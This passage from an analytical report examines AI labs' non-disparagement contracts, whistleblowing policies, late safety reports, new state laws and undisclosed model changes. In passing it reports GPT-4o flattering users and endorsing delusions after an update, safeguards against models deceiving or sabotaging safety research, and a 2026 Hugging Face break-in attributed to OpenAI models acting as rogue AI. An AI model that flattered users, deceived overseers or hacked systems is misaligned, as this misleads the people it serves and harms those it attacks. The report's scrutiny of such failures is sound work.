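The discovery of the contract should also change what people think about earlier years. An observer who believed in 2022 that former staff could speak freely would have reached the 3% in the first row. After learning about the contract in 2024, the same observer would have to revise that to 45%. The estimate rises because the observer has lost a reason to think the lab had no problem, even though nobody has revealed a new one.

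The calculation treats the ten people as independent, which former colleagues seldom are. If they influence one another and behave more like three independent people than ten, the chance of silence is 34% even when *p* is 0.3. Silence was therefore weaker evidence than the first row suggests, with or without a contract. If one of the ten refuses to sign and would still speak with probability 0.3, while the other nine are bound, the chance that nobody speaks falls from 82% to 58%.

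Ending the contracts does not necessarily bring *p* back to 0.3 either. In the comments on the LessWrong post, a former OpenAI employee who later worked with METR described stronger pressures against criticising labs. Ordinary confidentiality agreements cover anything a person observed inside the company. Labs can also retaliate informally, for example by collaborating less or making life harder for the critic's colleagues, and many researchers want outsiders to see them as neutral experts. This person had signed OpenAI's agreement and assumed it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism.

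### Doubts about the release

The same problem made it hard to tell whether OpenAI had kept its promise to release people. The *Canaries* post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but only five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them. Anyone still bound by the confidentiality clause could not complain that OpenAI had left them out, so a partial release would have looked much like a full one.

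The post asked former employees who were not bound by the agreement to say so publicly, which would make the silence of the others more noticeable. The idea came from warrant canaries, which are notices on a company's website saying that it has never received a secret government demand for customer data. If the company receives one, it removes the notice, and customers can infer why.

Some of the doubts came from the wording of OpenAI's messages. In one version, the company said that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which is weaker than cancelling it. Another version released people only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions. The former employee with ties to METR had also received only an informal email, although the original contract required both parties to sign any changes.

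Former employees also had innocent reasons for keeping quiet. One wanted to announce their release but noticed that the confidentiality clause still seemed to forbid mentioning the agreement. This person asked OpenAI's human resources department for permission and got it, but might otherwise have said nothing. Hilton thought others were taking time to decide what to say or did not want to be associated with a controversy.

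Piper argued in the discussion that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. As far as she knew, everyone who had signed since 2019 had received the email, except people with mutual agreements, who included Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get an email, but those she knew of had been able to get a release by asking. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed before the release all later told her they were free. She also argued that a secret exception would have been unpopular, hard to hide and of little use to OpenAI.

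Her interviews are better evidence that OpenAI released most of its former staff than that it released all of them. If it had released a random half, the chance that six particular people would all be among them would be under 2%. If it had released 90%, the chance would be 53%. The critics who replied to her were mostly worried that a few people had not been released, especially people who had gone on to work in AI policy or safety testing. They found it strange that so few of those people had said anything.

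Hilton and the critics also disagreed about how much harm the agreements had done in such jobs. Hilton thought OpenAI's use of them was highly inappropriate, but argued that officials and evaluators seldom need to disparage a company and that some signatories may never have noticed the clause. His critics answered that outsiders could not tell whether an evaluator's mild verdict on OpenAI was sincere. An evaluator who owns shares in a company can disclose this so that readers can allow for it, but these agreements prohibited signatories from disclosing that they had signed. The critics had the better argument on this point, because an evaluator is useful only if other people have reason to believe the results.

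### Anthropic's severance agreements

Within weeks, Anthropic faced questions about its own contracts. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, wrote there that he was confident, based on private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about the company or reveal the promise. He knew of no threat to vested equity but thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

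Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied for the company in LessWrong comments in July 2024 (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*), and another co-founder, Jack Clark, confirmed on Twitter that the reply was Anthropic's official position. McCandlish said that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The company had since decided that this practice conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns.

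McCandlish also expressed regret that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka called this a straightforward lie, because the agreements he knew about explicitly forbade people from mentioning them. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic in 2022, confirmed that his own agreement was explicit, though he thought McCandlish might not have known about it. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not claiming that it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. Habryka asked for a plain confirmation that it had, and felt he did not get one.

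Anthropic later released Nanda from his entire agreement, including the parts unrelated to safety. He took this as a good sign and said he did not think the company had acted that badly. Like OpenAI, Anthropic also said it would keep honouring mutual agreements.

People in the thread disagreed about how similar the two cases were. One commenter who had set up a company said that severance templates from a leading law firm and from an investor both contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses, and that Anthropic's staff could refuse to sign without losing anything they had already earned. OpenAI's staff could not, so Anthropic's conduct was less coercive and closer to ordinary corporate practice. The difference matters less to an outsider trying to interpret a former employee's silence, because a concealed promise not to criticise a company makes someone less likely to speak, whatever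 they received in exchange. Fewer former staff had probably signed at Anthropic than at OpenAI, though, because severance usually goes only to people a company dismisses or lays off.

Anthropic had started to change its contracts before Habryka wrote about them, which counts in its favour, but it had not told anyone. One commenter said the right time to speak up was May, when the news about OpenAI broke. Disclosing its own agreements then would have been much stronger evidence of good faith, because Anthropic would have accepted some embarrassment that it might have avoided by staying quiet. By July, its critics could reasonably suspect that it was admitting only what they already knew.

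### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees, Kokotajlo among them, published an open letter calling for "a right to warn about advanced artificial intelligence". The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) described it as a request for protection from retaliation when researchers raise concerns, either inside a company or in public. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

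1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or retaliate against such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide an anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns about risk with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise such concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
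4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other ways of raising the concern have failed.

OpenAI had already mostly met the first principle by dropping its non-disparagement clauses. The fourth was much more demanding, since it would let an employee decide that the internal process had failed and then publish company secrets. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported the group's broader complaint that OpenAI was putting growth first and had used hardball tactics to keep workers quiet.

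In the same month, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Unlike Vox's reporting, the complaint raised the danger that staff might be afraid to talk even to the government. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Altman about this concern on 1 August, saying that the agreements might be stifling disclosures that the law protects. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, also cited the non-disparagement clauses in their own letter to Altman.

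The whistleblowers' lawyer told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. An official finding would have let outsiders check OpenAI's account without relying on leaked documents.

### Whistleblowing policies and who has checked them

A whistleblowing policy tells staff how to report a concern and what protection they can expect. According to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* announcement, the company opened an anonymous reporting line in April 2024, a month before the Vox reports. In October, when no other leading AI company had published its whistleblowing policy, OpenAI published its own in full. The three-page document covered breaches of the company's AI safety rules as well as fraud, harassment and other misconduct.

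The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit based in Germany, then had specialists in employment law, business ethics and whistleblowing review the policy. They thought OpenAI's legal department had too much control over the process, because its first duty was to protect the company. They also found no independent oversight, no commitment to keep complainants informed, and no sign that the promise not to retaliate was legally enforceable. AIWI sent these findings to OpenAI's leadership, who said they were already revising the text.

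In the revised version, the *Raising Concerns Policy* dated 12 January 2026, OpenAI promises to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. For certain complaints, including those about retaliation, the company may follow up with the person who complained 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation. Staff may go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling OpenAI first.

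The policy offers less to someone worried that a model is dangerous. It separates misconduct, which OpenAI investigates, from "AI safety concerns", which its compliance team reviews with subject experts. The team may pass a safety concern to senior leaders or a committee of the board, or it may conclude that the right people have already made the decision. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. However, an intentional breach of the company's safety policies counts as misconduct, so how staff describe a problem can affect whether OpenAI investigates it.

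The policy also falls well short of the fourth principle in the open letter. It lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", as misconduct. Only an appendix for the European Union mentions that the law may protect people who go public in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. OpenAI said it fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for breaching its rules on sensitive information, a claim the researchers dispute.

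AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. By AIWI's preliminary count, OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed eight of the group's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. Staff still had no way to appeal, no assurance that the compliance team was independent of executives, and no published figures on how often people used the system or what happened to them. AIWI warned that well-informed employees might avoid the system for these reasons, especially if their complaint was about senior leaders. AIWI was judging the written policy, though, and OpenAI may do things in practice that the policy leaves out.

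Other labs published their policies later or not at all. In July 2025, the *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, advised Anthropic to publish its full policy, as OpenAI had. AIWI began a public campaign the same month, and its *Call on AI Companies* noted that five of the six companies it followed had not published their policies. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

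Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explained that the published part covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to documents that remain private. AIWI praised Anthropic as the first lab to publish without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That praise is generous, since AIWI had been campaigning for publication for five months and Anthropic's severance agreements had caused a smaller scandal. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic promised to use internal and external reviews to monitor how well the policy works.

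Reports under Anthropic's policy go to its responsible scaling officer, or to its president, Daniela Amodei, if they concern that officer. Commenters in the 2024 LessWrong discussion had worried about a similar arrangement because Amodei is the chief executive's sister. They wanted staff to be able to take a complaint about either sibling to someone outside the family. An Anthropic employee agreed to suggest another board member for such complaints, but AIWI's summary of the published policy mentions only the officer and the president.

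The table shows how far outsiders had been able to check the main US and British labs' policies by early 2026.

| Lab | Published policy | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy, October 2024, revised January 2026 | AIWI and specialists reviewed the 2024 text; AIWI made a preliminary assessment of the revision |
| Anthropic | Part of its policy, December 2025 | AIWI published first impressions |
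| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | None in full | No review of a complete published text |

The Future of Life Institute has also scored policies that the public cannot read, partly from companies' answers to a survey. In November 2025, its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave three of the eight companies points for stating explicitly in their policies that non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. No company received points for monitoring for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation. The scores depend on what the companies chose to disclose, and they measure what a policy promises, not whether employees who used it kept their jobs.

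The US National Labor Relations Board had found Meta's non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses unlawfully broad, according to Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), which also covered Meta's dispute with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director. In July 2026, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rated the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but found that the company was undermining the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

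## Safety reports published late or not at all

Anyone can see when a lab releases a model without a safety report, whereas a concealed contract can keep former employees quiet for years before outsiders learn of it. Disputes over missing reports are usually about whether the lab had promised one, and by when. During 2025, critics accused Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI of publishing reports that were late or thin, or of publishing none, but the promises they cited were open to interpretation.

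### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. It said the model beat rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins", but published nothing about safety tests. On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had still not published the report, or told them whether the British or American government's AI testing institute had examined the model.

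Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no report because the release was "experimental". She said Google put out experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback, and would publish a model card when it launched the finished product. But TIME reported in August that Google had opened the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, days before Doshi spoke.

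Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Fortune counted six pages and TIME eight, with only a brief section on safety. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) report that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". It gave no results from red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into dangerous answers such as instructions for making a bioweapon. Bankston thought Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have finished them and decided to hold back the results until the final version was ready. A short, late card is consistent with both explanations, but unfinished tests would be much more worrying than delayed results.

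On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with details of specific tests. Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking, but not to a dangerous level. It now mentioned outside testers, but did not name them in this document or in a longer technical report that followed in late June.

PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters on 30 June. On 29 August its British branch published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, with the signatures of 60 UK parliamentarians (a few more signed later). The signatories of PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google to do three things:

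1. Treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.
2. Set a timetable for publishing safety reports on all future models.
3. Name the government agencies and other outside organisations that test each model, and give the dates of their tests.

### What Google had promised

The letter relied on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and 15 other organisations accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Critics also cited a set of commitments Google made at the White House in July 2023. Both were voluntary, and neither included a deadline for safety reports.

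In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the company's safety evaluations and adversarial testing results. A model was in scope if it was "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Google's claims about its benchmark results made it difficult to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell outside this definition. If an experimental model open to hundreds of millions of people counts as a public release, Google owed a report. It eventually published one, so it broke the promise only if the promise included an unwritten deadline.

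There is a good case that Google's promise of a safety report implied a deadline. People who rely on such a report need it when they start using the model, so most would assume that a company promising one meant to publish it by then. A company that wanted two months could have said so. But this argument rests on what Google led people to expect, and Google's critics could not point to a written statement that set the deadline.

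In paragraph I of the Seoul text (UK and Republic of Korea governments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), companies also promised to assess a model's risks at every stage, "including before deploying that model or system", and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". That qualification left the use of outside evaluators largely to the company. Google said that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. Outsiders could not check this in March, but nobody has shown that it was false.

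The strongest part of the case against Google concerns paragraph VIII, in which companies promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" took part in assessing risks. The words "if at all" mean that Google could have kept the promise by saying that no government had tested the model. Instead it left direct questions unanswered, then referred to outside testers in a way that told readers almost nothing. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* drew a similar distinction between the two paragraphs, accusing Google of violating the spirit of paragraph I and the letter of paragraph VIII.

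Google kept the testers' names from the public in April but gave them to a reporter in August. It could have argued that paragraph VIII calls for a general description of how a company works with outsiders, which need not cover every model. The text also lets companies withhold some sensitive commercial information. Neither point would explain the difference between Google's decisions in April and August.

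### How serious the breach was

Google DeepMind denied breaking any commitment. In a statement quoted by Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, the company said that its models underwent safety checks "as part of our development process", including by the UK AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it on 25 March, although most readers would take the statement to mean that the institute had tested it before the public could use it. The company also waited until 157 days after the release to name three other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

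The admission about timing was probably worse for Google than the late report, because government testers can't warn a company about a dangerous model before release if they receive it afterwards. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico had already reported in April 2024 that three of four leading developers had not yet given the British institute the early access they had agreed to provide.

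Some people in the safety community thought the letter made too much of the episode. In an online discussion, one AI safety writer at first doubted that Google had broken any commitment, because none required a report on the day of release. The writer also argued that Meta and xAI were doing far worse, and that most of the danger came from models labs used internally, which a report at public release would do little to address. After reading PauseAI's analysis, the writer agreed that Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments but still did not care much about them.

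Another objection was that staff might rush their tests or neglect more important safety work to meet a strict same-day rule. A rule that allowed a month after release would avoid this. Under that rule, Google's first card would have been on time and its detailed results three days late.

PauseAI's supporters replied that the delay mattered mainly as a sign that Google had not tested the model thoroughly before release. They picked Google because its AI headquarters were in London, where British politicians had some influence, and because it had a better reputation for safety than Meta or xAI, so fewer people knew about its lapse. One supporter inferred from the British institute's late access that no outsider had tested the model beforehand. The evidence does not establish this, because Google did not say when the other three organisations received the model.

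Google's breach was limited. It published most of what it owed within five weeks, and the results did not reveal a danger it had been hiding. Its answers damaged its credibility more than the breach did, because they changed from "forthcoming" to "experimental" to a statement that obscured when the British institute had received the model. Google also did little of what the letter asked. It named some testers, but said only that it would publish a full report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this would leave out specialised versions, such as those trained for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

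The letter's organisers concluded that promises of this kind do not work. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that it was time for "real regulation". Hassabis later called for a US watchdog with the power to screen the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

### GPT-4.1, Llama 4 and Grok 4

OpenAI had been just as slow as Google a few weeks earlier. It released Deep Research, a tool that carries out long online investigations, in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, by TIME's count. In April it released GPT-4.1 and said it would publish no safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI did publish a report on its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, which scored higher than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

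The wording of the commitments gave OpenAI a better defence than Google had. The White House commitments covered only models more powerful than anything already available, and the Seoul text defined frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". OpenAI did not claim that GPT-4.1 met either description. But it did say that GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model that its tests had found to pose some risks, though not enough to prevent release. Even a company's second-best model can be more dangerous than anything the public has used before. A safety report would have shown whether GPT-4.1's risks were high enough to prevent its release.

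Meta published a model card for Llama 4, but it was about as short as Google's first card and drew similar criticism. The White House text listed topics for a report to cover but didn't specify how much detail each one needed. A company could therefore mention its evaluations briefly and claim to have kept the promise.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published no card when it launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. It could not easily have argued that the model was behind the frontier. At the launch Musk called it "better than Ph.D. level", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). xAI had not joined the White House commitments, but it had signed the Seoul ones. When Fortune asked whether a card existed, the company did not reply, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said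 that it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

Researchers at other labs objected publicly. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek all usually published such documents. Both researchers worked for xAI's competitors, and OpenAI had declined to publish a report on GPT-4.1 three months earlier. Even so, they were asking for something that most of the industry already did. Outsiders had also by then found Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions before answering political questions.

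xAI published its first model card some weeks after the launch, along with a risk management framework. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from AI Lab Watch, explained why this did little to reassure critics. For the risk of losing control of a model, xAI's standard for release was that the model should be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. The post argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. For misuse, the model had to answer fewer than one in 20 forbidden requests, but xAI did not report whether it had met that standard. The missing report had at least left open the possibility that xAI had a serious safety process it had not described.

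Google and OpenAI both answered their critics by arguing that their promises did not apply. Google said its model was experimental and not yet fully released, and OpenAI said its model was not frontier. If they were right, neither company broke its promise, which answers the charge of dishonesty. But in that case the promises also covered less than they had seemed to. Google's explanation left unclear whether it would call its next model experimental too, so it gave people no more reason to expect a report next time.

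### Later releases

Since then, OpenAI has generally published safety documents on the same day as its major releases. The table shows the delay for releases with clear dates, with Grok 4 for comparison.

| Model | Release | First safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | February 2025 | System card | 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short model card | 22 days |
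| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | xAI's first model card | Some weeks |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | System card | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Safety overview | None |

xAI has also published more than it did in 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covers malicious use and loss of control, and assesses whether the model could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. The company may not have kept this up. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported that it launched its next major model on 9 July 2026 without a card. The article appears to be the work of an AI reporter, so it is weak evidence, but the omission would be more serious than the one for Grok 4 because California law now required a report.

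### Laws that set a date

On the day xAI launched Grok 4, California state senator Scott Wiener announced he was expanding a bill, SB 53, to require the largest AI companies to disclose their safety practices. California enacted it in September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law requires every developer of frontier models to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also disclose their assessments of catastrophic risk. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes that they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. If the law had applied in March 2025, Google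 would have had to disclose this information when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The law's coverage depends partly on how much computing power a developer uses to train a model, so OpenAI could not escape it just by arguing, as it did about GPT-4.1, that some of its other models were better. The law does much less about reports that lack detail, and a model card as brief as Llama 4's might well be legal. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standard for disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

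Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or their compliance. They send their assessments of the risks from models they use internally to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to the law firm ZwillGen. State officials therefore learn something about unreleased models that the public might not.

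Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is a risk of imminent harm. The office will publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The summaries may show how often incidents happen but will be of little help to someone deciding which lab to trust.

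SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for them. Labs' whistleblowing policies had previously been voluntary. But late amendments narrowed the group of workers who qualify, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the changes also weakened safeguards critics had wanted.

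The incident rules had a larger gap. They did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an omission that Wiener called a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. It had opposed SB 53 before its models caused the incident, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI's request is some evidence of good faith, but lawmakers already had a strong reason to act when the company made it.

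New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law after amendments in March 2026. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California, but a company that investigates slowly may delay the start of that period. The Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules and enforce the act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

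Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Auditors could compare a lab's published claims with its private records, which journalists and campaigners cannot do.

Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code asks them to report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. Its deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

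These laws make timely reports more likely, but publishing on time now mostly shows that a lab obeys the law. It may earn the lab little goodwill, as with the imposed inspections in Nakayachi and Watabe's experiments.

### Complaints against OpenAI under SB 53

The first public test of the California law came within six weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, along with its system card. The model was the first OpenAI classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, its main safety framework. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking that framework and therefore the law.

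Nolan (2026) described the disagreement in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against a high-risk model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have it. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the new model's system card.

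Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect measures and its own experts' judgement.

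OpenAI's interpretation may be what it originally meant. But OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met the condition without an outside check, and it published its interpretation only when it needed to rely on it. This resembles Google's use of "experimental", except that a court could now decide what the words meant. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, so it is not publicly known whether that will happen.

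The Midas Project's September complaint, that OpenAI had released models without publishing their risk tiers, is easier to check. OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet legal requirements. In it, OpenAI committed to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in four areas: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the company then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

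OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had published evaluations of the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under that framework, including a finding that Astra posed a "critical" cyber risk, the framework's highest level. But the Midas Project pointed out that the framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face incident had just made prominent. OpenAI's statement of confidence gave critics nothing new to check. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, and if so, it could have answered much of the complaint by publishing them.

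Both complaints came from people comparing OpenAI's public documents with one another, which can reveal a missing risk tier but not a false test result. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

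In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defended the law as a first step that gives governments evidence for better rules later. They too thought California needed to become better able to evaluate models and to make sure it received enough information about serious incidents. Many of the experts who design checks on the labs also go on to work for them, including two people who contributed to or advised on this report and have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

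## Changes to released models that users were not told about

A system card describes the version of a model that the lab tested, but labs keep changing their models after release, usually without changing the name. California's law requires a new report only for a new or substantially modified model, so smaller changes may not need one. In several cases in 2025 and 2026, users of ChatGPT, Grok and Claude noticed odd answers before the companies explained what they had changed.

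### How a model changes under the same name

A chatbot's answers depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and also on everything the company puts around the model. They can change in at least four ways:

- The lab trains the model further and swaps in new weights. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of launching it.
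- The lab edits the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line telling Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep its messages short, and scores on one test fell by 3%.
- A program called a router sends the request to a different model. ChatGPT's "GPT-5" was really several models with a router choosing between them, as Fortune (2025) explained.
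- The servers that run the model develop a fault. The weights stay the same, but the answers get worse.

Default settings, such as how long a model reasons before it answers, can have similar effects.

For safety researchers, an undisclosed change to a released model means that a published evaluation may no longer describe the model people are using. Safeguards can also change what an evaluation measures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of a 2026 model, Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards block some requests and pass others to a weaker model. Claude Fable 5 scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures.

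Researchers can repeat a test to look for changes, but small ones are hard to detect. If a model's true score falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of independent questions needed in each run is roughly:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 80% to 77%, *n* is about 2,900 questions, but many benchmarks have only a few hundred. The researcher must also have tested the model before the change, which nobody knows to do if the lab gives no warning.

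### The GPT-4o flattery update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon reported that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions, according to VentureBeat (2025). Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI responded by editing the system prompt on Sunday, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

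OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and promised better training and testing. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, had called that post "relatively thin" and was delighted when OpenAI published a much more detailed one on 2 May.

The second post explained how OpenAI thought the update had gone wrong. During training, the model writes responses, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to produce high-scoring kinds of responses. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

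OpenAI also revealed that some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned with its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the new version because the standard evaluations looked good and a small group of users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

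OpenAI's admission that its testers had doubts is fairly good evidence of candour, because outsiders would probably never have learned about them otherwise. The admission made the company look careless but also made its account easier to believe. Outsiders still had to take OpenAI's word for the cause, because they could not see the reward signals and could no longer use the withdrawn model in ChatGPT.

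OpenAI had not announced the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle. It said it would now tell users about changes to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and explain their known limitations. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, and to let volunteers try some models early.

### Routing in ChatGPT

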